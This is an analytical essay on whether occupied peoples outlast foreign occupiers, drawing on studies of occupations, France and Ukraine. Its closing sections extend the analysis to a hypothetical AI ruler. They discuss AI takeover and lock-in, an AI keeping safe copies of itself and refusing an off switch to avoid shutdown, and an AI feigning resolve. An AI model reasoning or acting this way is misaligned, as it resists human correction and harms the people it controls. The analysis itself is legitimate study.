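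This evidence still doesn't prove that occupiers lose because they care less. Foreign soldiers usually don't speak the local language and can't tell a farmer from a guerrilla. Lyall's comparison of Russian and Chechen sweeps suggests that this ignorance can make sweeps much less effective. An occupier with the resolve of a native government but no local knowledge might still lose, and no large dataset has separated the effects of weak resolve from those of poor local knowledge.

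### Measuring resolve before the war is over

None of these studies measures resolve directly. The losses a side accepted are known only afterwards, and they understate the resolve of winners, who may have been willing to lose far more. Official statements are a poor guide, as France's claims about Algeria showed. Settlers, borders and past invasions are better evidence, but they don't show how much the public will accept when the losses are real, and leaders may not know that either.

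Sullivan's approach avoids some of this difficulty, since a researcher can often judge a war's aim early on. But aims can change during a war, as when Russia started its second war in Chechnya to repel a raid and finished by imposing a new government. If researchers classify a war by its final aim, they may be counting ambitions adopted during the war that made it long and costly, and the link between hard aims and failure will look stronger than it is.

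It can also be unclear when a war is over. The appendix on colonial wars lists the Quit India movement, which Britain had suppressed by 1944, three years before it left India. A dataset that stops when the violence ends would record a British success, although the movement got what it wanted. The same appendix treats the Dutch and the British as separate participants in Indonesia's war of independence, while Lyall and Wilson's list includes only the Dutch. At least a dozen of the 18 wars the appendix adds were colonial victories, many of them short. Earlier lists had evidently missed several wars that the strong side won easily, so they probably made weak actors look more successful than they were.

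### Wars that nobody fought

A larger problem is that these samples all contain only conflicts that became wars. Arreguín-Toft's threshold was an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year. The samples therefore leave out people who submitted at once and those whose resistance stayed small.

Suppose that strong states take over 100 weak peoples. Seventy submit because they think resistance is hopeless, and 30 fight, of whom 10 win. In a study of wars, the weak would win a third of the time, but only a tenth of the conquered peoples freed themselves. One of the 70 could not expect a one-in-three chance if it decided to fight, since the 30 presumably fought because they had mountains, foreign friends or an enemy who seemed likely to give up.

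Selection also works in the other direction. Strong states leave some weak ones alone because they expect a long and bitter resistance. These cases are successes for the weak side's resolve, perhaps its greatest, but they are missing from the statistics because no war was fought. Since researchers can't observe either group properly, they can't say whether the published figures are too high or too low for weak peoples in general.

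Selection probably hides some of the effect of resolve. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores the most points, because short people rarely become professionals unless they are exceptionally good at something else. Similarly, a state with little resolve will usually start a war only if it expects an easy one, and a people with little resolve will usually fight only if it has some other advantage. Because whatever both sides can see beforehand has already influenced whether they fight, we can learn most from the wars that happen about the things that at least one side got wrong.

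## What studies of military occupations show

Samples of wars leave out peoples who submitted without a fight. Studies of military occupations include some of them, because an occupation begins when an outside power takes control of a territory, whether or not anyone there fights back. These studies also differ in measuring whether the occupying government got what it wanted from the territory, which it can fail to do even if its army wins every battle.

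### Occupiers that meant to leave

David Edelstein's *Occupational Hazards* (2004) examined 24 occupations that began between 1815 and 1982. He counted an occupation as a success if it left the occupier's interests secure long after the troops had gone and justified the resources it took. Seven succeeded, four had mixed results and 13 failed. Six of the seven successes date from the end of the Second World War: Italy, Japan, West Germany, western Austria, North Korea and Japan's Ryukyu Islands. The other was the Allied occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat. Edelstein's 2011 book of the same title covers 26 cases and still has only seven successes.

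Edelstein attributes the failures to a dilemma. The occupier wants to leave behind a stable government that won't threaten it, which usually takes years. But the longer foreign troops stay, the more the local people resent them and the more impatient the occupier's own public becomes. If the occupier leaves early, it may have to come back. The United States left Cuba in 1902, after four years, and returned in 1906. An occupier that stays faces growing resistance and may still fail to get the government it wants. Britain invaded Egypt in 1882 and promised a short stay. By one count, it said it intended to leave nearly 120 times in the next 25 years, but it did not fully leave until 1954.

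Edelstein calls Britain's occupation of Egypt a failure because it was long and costly and provoked a strong nationalist movement. The historian Niall Ferguson calls it a success because Britain kept safe passage through the Suez Canal. Both readings are reasonable, so the failure rate depends partly on what one thinks the occupier was entitled to expect.

Edelstein's own list also gives little direct support to the idea that success takes time. The median successful occupation lasted seven years, and the median failed one lasted twelve. This doesn't refute the idea, because failing occupiers may stay longer since they haven't achieved their goals, but it does show that patience alone isn't enough. American troops, for example, spent 19 years in Haiti and achieved little.

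Edelstein thinks three conditions can ease the dilemma. The local people may recognise that they need help, usually because a war has destroyed their country. They and the occupier may fear the same outside enemy. Or the occupier may convince them that it will leave and let them govern themselves. Five of the seven occupations where people wanted help succeeded, while 11 of the 13 where they didn't want it failed. In 1945, Americans were much more welcome in Japan, which was in ruins, than in Korea, which had suffered little damage and had just escaped decades of Japanese rule.

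| Condition | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wanted help rebuilding | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Partly | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared outside threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No threat | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Threat from within the territory | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Credible promise to leave | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly credible | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Not credible | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The pattern looks strong, but it depends heavily on occupations that began between 1943 and 1945, including every one with a shared outside threat. A common enemy may always make people more tolerant of foreign troops, or the early Cold War may have been unusual in several ways at once. Italy, West Germany and western Austria met all three conditions, and Japan came close, so we can't tell from these cases which condition mattered most.

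Announcing a departure date also causes problems for an occupier. People may not believe it, because nobody can punish a powerful state for staying longer. If they do believe it, the occupier's opponents can wait for it to leave. A peace agreement gave the international force in Bosnia only twelve months from late 1995, which encouraged the former enemies to prepare for another round of fighting. Edelstein prefers a gradual handover that depends on cooperation. The Allies did this in Italy from 1943, returning the south to Italian control as their armies moved north.

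On Edelstein's list, six of the 17 occupations that tried to rebuild a country's politics and economy succeeded, compared with one of the seven that sought only security. This seems to conflict with Sullivan's finding that aims requiring compliance fail more often, but all six successes came from the same few years in the 1940s, so they are weak evidence that ambitious occupations do better elsewhere.

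The most important limit on Edelstein's study is his choice of cases. He defined an occupation as temporary control by a state that claims no permanent right to the territory. He therefore left out annexations, most colonies, and wartime conquests such as German rule in France and Japanese rule in South-East Asia. He also left out Soviet control of most of Eastern Europe. The occupiers he studied intended, at least at first, to leave.

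Much of Edelstein's dilemma comes from the occupier's own wish to leave. A ruler that meant to stay forever would not have to choose between leaving too soon and staying too long, but it also couldn't calm people by promising to leave. They might resent it more than they would a temporary occupier. Edelstein's figures can't show whether that resentment would be enough to remove it, because his sample doesn't include rulers that meant to stay. An AI ruler whose interest in control did not fade would be outside the sample for the same reason.

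### Dictating terms to local leaders

Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, studied a larger group of 137 occupations that resulted from wars between states from 1815 to 2003. Marcum argues that an occupier most needs to influence local politicians, because they have to accept its terms and carry them out. These politicians usually have good reasons to refuse or cheat. Accepting the occupier's demands can lose them support at home, and they may expect to escape the demands once the occupier loses interest.

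An occupier can deal with this by dictating, by which Marcum means giving local leaders only the choice of whether to comply with its terms. The choice exposes the leaders who will never cooperate, so the occupier can work with the rest. After Napoleon's final defeat, the Allies restored Louis XVIII to the French throne but did not trust his government to meet the terms of the peace, so they kept an army in northern France for three years to press it to comply. The occupation succeeded even though the army deliberately avoided coercing French civilians and no outside enemy threatened France.

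Marcum found that dictating to local leaders was more strongly associated with success than almost anything else he measured, while accommodating them showed no clear benefit. By his main estimates, an occupation with an otherwise even chance of success would have about a 92 per cent chance if the occupier dictated to local leaders, and about a 7 per cent chance if it faced an insurgency. Longer occupations also did worse, as did those in which the occupier used violence against civilians, though the evidence on violence is weaker.

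These are associations, and in some of them the causation may run the other way. An occupier is more likely to dictate when it is already in a commanding position, and an insurgency may grow because an occupation is failing for other reasons. Unlike Edelstein, Marcum found no significant effect of an outside threat. But he recorded only whether the occupier saw a rival as a threat, because he found it too hard to establish what the local population thought. Edelstein's condition requires both to fear the same enemy, so the two results don't really contradict each other.

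Dictating to local leaders can work only if they can deliver what they agree to. The Japanese government could, because its civil service still functioned and people obeyed it. The governments that Moscow and Washington supported in Kabul controlled too little of the countryside to do the same. A population with no leader who can surrender on its behalf may be harder to rule than one with a strong government.

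### What a ruthless conqueror can take

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied the kind of conquerors that Edelstein left out. He examined what they extracted from industrial societies, including German-occupied western Europe, the Japanese empire and Soviet-controlled Eastern Europe, and concluded that a ruthless conqueror can take a great deal. Many people had argued that a conqueror could not profit from a modern economy because it is too complex and its people are too nationalistic.

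An industrial society gives a conqueror more to take because it produces much more than its people need to survive. Its people also depend on wages, rations, fuel and electricity, all of which the conqueror can cut off. Most people might want to stop work in protest, but anyone who does so alone risks prison and hunger for no result. Repression keeps them from organising a protest large enough to matter, so they go to work.

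The clearest example is France, which had to pay Germany's occupation costs under the 1940 armistice. Germany set these at 400 million francs a day, far more than its troops cost, and spent the surplus on French goods. Altogether, Germany took roughly a third of French output in most years of the occupation, and more in 1943.

Organised refusal failed in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. French and Belgian troops occupied it in January 1923 to collect coal that Germany owed as reparations. The German government called on workers and officials not to cooperate and paid them while they stayed at home. The occupiers got little coal at first. But the payments helped destroy the German currency, and that September the government called off the campaign. Coal deliveries then recovered. The workers' resistance had depended on the government's support, much as Rhodesia's white government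 could fight only while South Africa helped pay for the war.

Liberman's evidence shows what a conqueror can take over a few years, not what it can take indefinitely. Germany was running down France's stocks and machinery to win a war, and in 1943 its demand for French labour drove thousands of young men into the resistance. Allied armies then ended the occupation, so nobody knows how long Germany could have continued. The Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe for four decades. It took large reparations at first, but by the 1970s it was supplying its satellites with cheap oil, partly to keep them stable.

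These conquerors also needed local people to run the factories, railways and police. A ruler that could use machines for this work would not need local people to do it.

### Who resisted in occupied France

Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. German forces then governed the north and the Atlantic coast directly, while a French government based in Vichy and led by Marshal Philippe Pétain administered most of the south. German troops moved into the south in November 1942, but French officials there stayed in their posts.

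In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (2018), Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro use occupied France to dispute the common view that nationalism makes people resist foreign rule. France was highly nationalistic, yet its elites widely supported collaboration and most people passively accepted it. Resisters and collaborators were both nationalists, so nationalism can't explain why someone chose one side over the other.

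Their own explanation combines what people expected from the war with what they wanted at home. In 1940 many right-wing nationalists thought Germany would win, so resisting would achieve nothing, while collaborating would let them suppress their rivals on the French left. Their persecution of the left then helped to create the resistance. In *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, Monteiro and Kocher report early support for this from a file of about 160,000 cards that French historians compiled after the war. They found that the intensity of both German repression and French resistance in a place depended on how common political extremists, on the left and right, were there.

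This is a problem for Mack's claim that occupation unites the occupied. People may have a great deal at stake and still disagree about who threatens it most. An occupier can also help one local faction against another, as Moscow helped the Kadyrovs in Chechnya.

Letting some local people govern might therefore reduce resistance. This is hard to test because occupiers tend to hand power to locals in places that are already quiet. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, thought they could avoid this problem by comparing municipalities near the boundary between the German and Vichy zones. The boundary often cut through areas that had been much alike, so they treated its exact position as a natural experiment, in which something close to chance puts similar places under different conditions. They concluded that French administration had significantly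 lowered resistance. They attributed this to co-optation, because groups with a share of power were less likely to resist and violence was worse where excluded groups were strong.

Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, replied that the position of the line was not close to random. Germany had drawn it partly to keep important double-track railways on its own side, because it needed them to move troops. Double-track railways can carry trains in both directions at once, and resisters sabotaged them because they were so useful to the Germans. The German zone might have seen more sabotage just because it had more of these railways.

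The table gives their results for municipalities within 20 kilometres of the line, using Ferwerda and Miller's own counts of sabotage. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| Average acts of sabotage where there was a double-track railway | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Average acts of sabotage where there was none | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Share of municipalities with a double-track railway | 28% | 10% |
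| Average acts of sabotage in all municipalities | 0.80 | 0.41 |

Municipalities in the German zone had about twice as much sabotage on average as those in the Vichy zone, but only because a larger share of them had railways. Among municipalities with railways, the German zone had slightly less sabotage than the Vichy zone, and the same was true among those without railways.

The result is similar for armed attacks on German personnel and their collaborators. Kocher and Monteiro made eight comparisons that took railways into account. Only two of the differences were in the direction that Ferwerda and Miller expected, and none of the eight was statistically significant.

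Ferwerda and Miller responded in a 2015 working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*, and the critics published their article the following year. The railway argument seems strong enough that the original comparison can't be relied on, but it doesn't prove that local government makes no difference. Only 31 places within five kilometres of the line had railways. They averaged 3.41 acts of sabotage in the German zone and 2.33 in the Vichy zone. A real effect of moderate size could easily go undetected in so few places.

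Co-optation may still have mattered, since Kocher and his colleagues also think that exclusion and persecution drove the left to resist. It remains unclear whether French rule in itself made people more obedient. In Italy, direct German rule may have had longer-lasting political effects. *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2021) compares northern Italian areas that Germany ran directly with neighbouring areas that it left to Italian Fascists. The German-run areas suffered harsher persecution and gave more support to radical opposition after the war. As in France, the comparison depends on whether the two sets of areas were alike beforehand.

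### How long people expect the occupier to stay

French collaborators who expected a German victory were guessing about the future. In *National identity after conquest* (2025), Christopher Carter and Daniel Gingerich present a formal model in which such guesses determine whether an occupier can change a people's national identity. The model covers occupiers that mean to keep a territory. These occupiers commonly reward people who adopt their nationality and discriminate against those who keep their old one. The model shows when this policy works and when it backfires.

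Whether discrimination weakens the old national identity depends largely on how long parents expect the occupier to stay. A child who grows up attached to the old nation will suffer discrimination as an adult only if the occupier is still there. If parents think it will soon be gone, they can pass on the old identity without harming the child's prospects. Discrimination then makes them more determined to do so, and their extra effort more than makes up for the income they lose. If they think the occupier will stay, more of them give in, because the same loyalty could keep the child from having a career.

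A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how one policy can have opposite effects. Let b be the value parents place on passing on the old identity, and D the harm that discrimination does to an adult who keeps it. Let p be the parents' estimate of the chance that the occupier will still be there when the child grows up. Finally, suppose that each unit of discrimination makes parents more determined by an amount a. The pull of the old identity is then

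b + aD − pD, which is the same as b − (p − a)D.

More discrimination strengthens the old identity if p is smaller than a and weakens it if p is larger. Suppose b is 10 and a is 0.4.

| Discrimination (D) | Occupier will probably leave (p = 0.2) | Occupier will probably stay (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate (20) | 14 | 2 |
| Severe (40) | 18 | −6 |

Parents raise the child in the old identity as long as the number is above zero. Without discrimination, how long they expect the occupier to stay makes no difference. Severe discrimination nearly doubles the pull of the old identity if parents expect the occupier to leave, but eliminates that pull if they expect the occupier to stay. The families in the two columns care equally about their nation and live under the same policy, and differ only in whether they expect the occupier to leave.

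Expectations of this kind can also be self-fulfilling. If most parents think foreign rule is permanent, fewer children will grow up wanting to end it, which makes it more likely to last. An occupier therefore has a strong reason to convince people that its rule is permanent, and its opponents have a strong reason to keep them in doubt. Carter and Gingerich think credible treaties and plebiscites matter because they change these expectations.

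Two long occupations illustrate the model. Chile captured the Peruvian province of Tacna in 1880, and a treaty three years later promised a vote on its future. The two countries never agreed on how to hold the vote, so people in Tacna could go on hoping. Chile returned the province in 1929. In the 1860s, Prussia took Northern Schleswig, which had a large Danish-speaking population. An 1866 treaty between Prussia and Austria also promised a vote there, but the two powers cancelled the promise in 1878.

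An occupier that promises a vote may not hold a fair one. The University of Virginia's *Fall 2023 Center Grant Recipients* (2023) describes a related project by the same two researchers on how occupiers rig plebiscites. The project uses records of more than 3,000 people who registered to vote in Tacna in 1926.

Two cases chosen to illustrate a model can't test it properly, and Northern Schleswig fits the model only partly. Its people voted in 1920, after Germany had lost the First World War and more than forty years after the promise was cancelled, and about three-quarters chose Denmark. Either many families had kept expecting German rule to end, or they valued being Danish enough to accept a lasting penalty. The Baltic peoples' claim to independence also survived decades of rule that most people expected to continue.

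Carter and Gingerich seem to disagree with Edelstein, who thinks people accept an occupation more readily if they believe it will end. But Edelstein is explaining whether people fight now, while Carter and Gingerich are explaining what people teach their children. People who are sure that an occupier will leave can keep their identity without fighting, and those who are sure it will stay may see no use in fighting. Armed resistance may therefore be most likely when people think the occupier could stay but that they could still make it leave. Mack also thought that people need some hope of success before they will fight.

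### Russian-occupied Ukraine

By 2025 Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine. It had annexed Crimea in 2014 and in September 2022 claimed four more regions, which it did not fully control. Because Russia said openly that it meant to stay, it was the kind of occupier that Carter and Gingerich have in mind and that Edelstein leaves out.

Russia was also making it very hard for people in the occupied areas to remain Ukrainian. They needed Russian passports for pensions, medical care and secure ownership of their homes. In March 2025 the Russian interior minister said that about 3.5 million people in the four regions had received one. That month President Putin ordered Ukrainian citizens without Russian papers to regularise their status or leave by 10 September. The Russian education ministry also moved to drop Ukrainian from the curriculum in the occupied regions from that school year.

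The number of passports is a poor measure of how people felt, because someone can accept a passport to get insulin and still think of themselves as Ukrainian. Parents' behavior at home is better evidence. According to Ukrainian officials, tens of thousands of children in the occupied areas were still studying secretly in Ukrainian schools online, even though discovery could bring interrogation or worse. Their families were taking a large risk for an identity that would be useful to the children mainly if Russia left. But these students were a small minority of the children there, and fear could explain why others stopped as well as a change of loyalty could.

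Ukrainian agents and local partisans also kept sabotaging railways and killing officials who worked for Russia, but they did not seriously threaten Russian control. Many of the people most likely to resist had already fled, and Russian security services had detained or tortured many others. Nobody could conduct a reliable poll there, so the relative quiet doesn't show that most people accepted Russian rule.

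The families' expectations also depended on decisions in other countries. Most governments refused to recognise the annexations, which gave people some reason to think Russian rule might end. In November 2025 an American peace plan proposed recognising Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as Russian in practice. If Carter and Gingerich are right, such recognition could weaken Ukrainian identity in those regions even if Russia governed them no differently, because more parents would expect their children to spend their lives under Russian rule.

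## Whether an AI's will to keep control could fade

Families in occupied Ukraine could hope that Russia would one day have a different president. All the rulers that peoples have outlasted so far were human, and humans age, quarrel, lose interest and die. An AI ruler, meaning one or more AI systems that hold lasting control over people against their will, might do none of these things. No such ruler has existed, so arguments about one rest on theory and on a few experiments with much more modest tasks.

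### Three reasons an AI might hold on

The claim that an AI's interest in control would never waver could mean three things, each with different consequences for anyone trying to outlast the AI.

An AI might value control for its own sake and without limit. In the v/c model, a ruler with an unlimited v never chooses to quit. People could still force it to stop by exhausting its resources, as Rhodesia's leaders feared would happen to them.

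Or an AI might want control as a means to something else. The philosopher Simon Goldstein gives the usual reason for expecting this in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025): whatever goal an AI has, more power, autonomy and resources will help it get there. A ruler like this collects a benefit every year, so the v/c model needs a small change. Let y be what control yields each year, c what it costs, and a what the AI could gain by using the same resources elsewhere. The AI should stay as long as

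y − c > a.

Suppose y is 100, c is 20 and a is 50. Control is then worth 30 a year more than the alternative. Resistance that adds 25 to the yearly cost could continue for centuries without making the ruler leave. If resistance adds 35 and looks permanent, the ruler should leave at once. Past losses don't affect this decision, so holding out longer achieves nothing unless it raises the yearly cost of control or makes control less useful.

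The last possibility is that an AI keeps control because it expects people to shut it down if they regain power. This would make it more like a settler regime than a distant empire. Its v would be very high but would depend on what it expected people to do afterwards. Rhodesia's whites gave up power partly in return for protected property and reserved seats in parliament, and an AI that feared only deletion might do the same for a promise to keep it running, if it believed the promise. It might also keep copies of itself somewhere safe, and would then have less reason to fight to the end, like the settler families who could move to South Africa.

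These motives would be hard to tell apart from outside, since any of them would lead an AI to crush a weak revolt. Control might even continue without a motive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI-run process can persist without any desire for self-preservation, because of ordinary design choices and because institutions depend on it. The AI would then have no will to wear down, so people who wanted to end its control would have to persuade the others who relied on it.

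### Whether an AI would have politics

In Mack's account, occupiers lost because the people who funded and fought a war could turn against the people running it. A single AI has no voters, taxpayers or conscripts. A model that treats a whole side as one person, with one v and one c, is crude for France or the United States but might describe a single AI fairly well.

An AI that answered to nobody wouldn't necessarily be harder to outlast, because politics also kept human occupiers in wars they no longer wanted, including both occupiers of Afghanistan. Such an AI could abandon a losing venture as soon as the venture stopped being worthwhile, though it would be under no pressure to leave before then.

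If several AIs ruled together, they might disagree as rival elites do. Goldstein's analysis allows for one powerful agent, a swarm of identical ones, or a government of AIs that differ from each other. He suggests that people could make it harder for AIs to act together by building them with very different designs, so that they think differently. Identical copies would probably cooperate more easily, but having the same goal doesn't guarantee it, because copies that each want to be in charge are rivals. Copies could also see different information and reach different conclusions about whether a revolt was worth fighting.

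New leaders helped to end the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and an AI's successor could similarly help to end AI rule. Even an AI that never ages may need to retrain itself or build a better system to stay ahead of rivals. Each change could alter the ruler's goals, leaving it more or less determined to keep control.

Politics could still undermine an AI that relied on human backers. If it held power partly on behalf of a company, an army or a dictator, those backers could tire of the arrangement, fall out with each other or switch sides, as Portugal's officers did. An AI that no longer needed its backers would not have this weakness.

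The AI could also find better uses for its resources, as de Gaulle did when he decided that Algeria was holding France back. Growing richer would give the AI more to do elsewhere, which raises a and makes it less willing to stay, but control would also take a smaller share of its resources, which makes it more willing. Leaving people alone could also be dangerous for the AI if they might build a rival AI. In that case, v would include the value of preventing this, much as Soviet leaders held Czechoslovakia partly to stop a revolt from spreading.

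### The case for lock-in

The best-known argument that an AI's goals could last indefinitely is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises and extends it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that earlier rulers lost control of the future because they died, could not fix the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities, could remove all three limits.

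MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants a constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it, then gives the AGI authority over robot soldiers and police. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. If later versions change as they learn, the original can be reloaded to check whether they still follow the constitution. Americans would have a similar check if they could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

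The method could also preserve a person. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to train a close imitation of himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The copies might not have got along, since each would presumably have wanted to give the orders. An AGI whose goal was to uphold a constitution would avoid that problem.

A ruler could also weaken its subjects' will to resist. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support it, because most of them would be AIs designed to do so, and the dictator could eventually choose the preferences of biological children as well. The subjects would then lose their resolve before the ruler did. The Soviet Union had begun to achieve this in Latvia and Estonia by much slower means.

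None of this has to work perfectly at the start. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40. The argument works only if the risk of losing power falls at every stage. If each stage has a 10 per cent chance of failure, the chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 35 per cent, and it falls towards zero as the stages continue. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, the chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent.

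To outlast its subjects, however, an AI would only have to keep its goals for longer than they kept theirs, which could be far less than 10,000 years. The Baltic peoples kept their claim to independence alive for fifty years and might not have managed another fifty. So doubts about the very distant future don't much help people hoping to outlast an AI.

A more important doubt is that the procedure requires someone who knows how to give an AGI exactly the goal they want, which nobody can yet do reliably. An AI ruler would face the same problem with its successors. Until it solved that problem, it would have to either stay as it was and risk being overtaken, or build something that might not share its goals. This could make an AI cautious about improving itself, at least for a while.

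Lock-in preserves goals, but a fixed goal can require different actions as conditions change. An AI that wanted to make as much steel as possible, and ruled people only to get their iron, would leave when it found better iron elsewhere, even though its goal had not changed. Lock-in guarantees lasting rule only if ruling is part of the goal or remains the best way to achieve it. MacAskill accepts that even a global dictator might later reflect and give up power, though he thinks dictators are less likely than most people to hear the arguments that would change their minds.

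### Experiments on keeping to a goal

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, keep to the goals people give them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. For example, the instructions told an agent to maximise profits, while news stories and emails from colleagues urged it to cut carbon emissions. All four models drifted from their goal to some degree, but the best kept to it almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process).

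Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Over 30 rounds of trading, all the newer models kept to the goal apart from minor fluctuations, while an older model included for comparison drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over a portfolio from the older model, with a record of everything it had done. Several drifted too. Some continued in the wrong direction, while others seemed to recognise the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

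If this happened to an AI ruler, a successor that read its predecessor's records might copy the predecessor's actions instead of doing what it was supposed to do. That could weaken the will to rule or prolong it. In another test, the researchers reversed an agent's goal halfway through, and two of the models consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

An AI's will to control could also harden through what Arike and colleagues call intrinsification, in which an AI that seeks money or power as a means may come to treat it as an end. To look for early signs of this, they told agents to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to their main one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the further the agents strayed from the main goal afterwards. If an AI ruler behaved like this, it might take control for a limited purpose and keep it after the purpose had gone. But the experiment shows only that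 habits in a long record can influence what a model does next, not that a model comes to value power for its own sake.

An agent's existing values affect which instructions it abandons. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents rules that favoured one value over another, and put comments in the code arguing for the opposite (*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*). When GPT-5 mini was told to put speed before security, it broke the rule more and more often, and did so every time by the ninth of 12 tasks. When told to put security first, it rarely broke the rule. By analogy, people might be able to argue an AI out of ruling them if ruling conflicted with values it had learned in training, but they would have much less chance if ruling agreed with those values.

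Newer agents work for much longer. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build computer games from scratch in *3D GameDev Arena*. The runs averaged about 1,000 calls to the model, and the agents rarely lost track of the goal. This makes it harder to believe that an AI ruler would forget what it was doing.

We can infer very little about rulers from these results. The agents pursued newly assigned goals for hours at most, met no resistance, and had nothing to lose by stopping. Researchers also lack an agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). If an AI ruler withdrew from a city, people there might not know whether it was losing interest or had found a way to control them with fewer resources.

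### Facing an opponent that may never quit

People's beliefs about an AI's will could matter as much as the will itself. Game theorists have studied wars of attrition in which one side might be a "committed type" that will never give up. In *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986) added a fixed "irrational" strategy for each player to the standard game. They showed that this can leave only one reasonable outcome, in which the weaker player, such as the more impatient one, concedes immediately.

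In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) model a dispute in which each side suspects that the other might never concede. A rational side that knew its opponent would never concede would give up at once, because waiting would only leave it worse off. A rational side can therefore gain by acting as if it will never concede. The longer it holds out, the more convincing it becomes, because a side willing to concede would probably have done so by then.

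In equilibrium, both sides must become certain at the same moment that they face a committed opponent. If one side convinced the other earlier, the other would give up then, and the first, expecting this, would stop conceding beforehand and wait to win. So the side whose reputation would grow too slowly must concede at the start with some probability. If it doesn't concede then, its reputation rises enough for both sides to reach certainty together.

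The rule can be applied to the invented example in which the occupied value winning ten times as much as the occupier, and the occupier quits at a rate of 0.1 a year and the occupied at 0.2. Let z be the chance at the start that a side is committed and λ the rate at which it quits. Its reputation takes

T = −ln(z)/λ

years to become complete. The side with the longer T is weaker and concedes at the start with probability 1 − ze^(λT), where z and λ are its own and T is its opponent's. In the table, the occupier is an AI ruler.

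| Chance the ruler is committed | Chance the people are committed | Who may concede at the start | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | The ruler | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | The ruler | 29% |
| 50% | 1% | The people | 96% |

In the standard game, the occupied lost two times out of three because they cared more. That strange result disappears in the top row, where there is a small and equal doubt about whether each side would ever give up, and the ruler usually leaves immediately. In the bottom row, the people still value winning ten times as much as an ordinary ruler would, but they nearly always give in because there is an even chance that this ruler will never stop. In the middle row, where both sides look stubborn, the ruler leaves at the start 29 per cent of the time, and another 46 per cent of contests end within about three and a half years. In the remaining 25 per cent, both sides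 are committed and never give up.

An AI with only a modest interest in control would benefit from this fear as much as one that could never give up control. It would therefore have good reason to seem unshakeable, so people would have reason to distrust what it said about itself. If people treated the lock-in arguments as certain, they might submit to a ruler they could have outlasted. Similarly, in Carter and Gingerich's model of national identity, parents who think foreign rule is permanent help to make it so.

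People might still sensibly fight on, for several reasons. In the game, conceding ends the losses, so the game gives no reason to surrender to a ruler that would kill or torture people afterwards. The game also gives both sides unlimited resources. A committed ruler with limited resources can be exhausted, so people who think they can outlast its supplies have a reason to try. Populations also rarely concede all at once. Most Lithuanians had stopped resisting Soviet rule long before the last partisans did, and a ruler that expects some of its subjects never to give up has to take into account the losses from fighting them indefinitely.

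### Bargaining with an AI ruler

Attrition games usually end with one side getting everything, but most conflicts end in a deal. Goldstein applies a standard bargaining model to a possible war between people and AIs. Two sides, A and B, want to divide resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the resources. A can expect p(1 − d) from war and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which is less than 1, so there is always some division that both prefer to fighting.

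Suppose that an AI ruler has a 90 per cent chance of defeating a revolt that would destroy 20 per cent of what the two sides are fighting over. If they fight, the ruler can expect 72 per cent of the original total and the people 8 per cent. Both sides would therefore do better with any deal that leaves the people between 8 and 28 per cent. So people who couldn't hope to overthrow the ruler might still win considerable freedom by making sure a revolt would do a lot of damage.

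Whether such a deal is possible depends on why the AI wants control. If it wants control as a means to something else, people can offer it that instead, perhaps in trade. For example, if it wants to survive, they can offer to keep it running. If it values control itself without limit, it might accept a smaller share to avoid a real risk of losing everything, but it would not give up any control just to save money.

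Goldstein gives three main reasons why AIs and people could fail to make peace even if both would gain from it. One is that they may disagree about who would win a war. AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody can fully explain how an AI system reaches its decisions, and there has been no earlier war between people and AIs to learn from. In the example, if the people thought they had a 40 per cent chance of winning, they would demand at least 0.32. The AI would still want 0.72, so no division could satisfy both.

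The two sides may not trust each other to keep a bargain. If the AI is getting stronger, people can expect it to demand better terms later, so they may prefer to fight while they still have a chance. Some concessions would also change who is stronger. An off switch, for example, would protect people from an AI that broke its word, but it would also put the AI in their power. An AI that wants control only to survive would have more reason to refuse an off switch than any other guarantee, even though it is the one people would most want.

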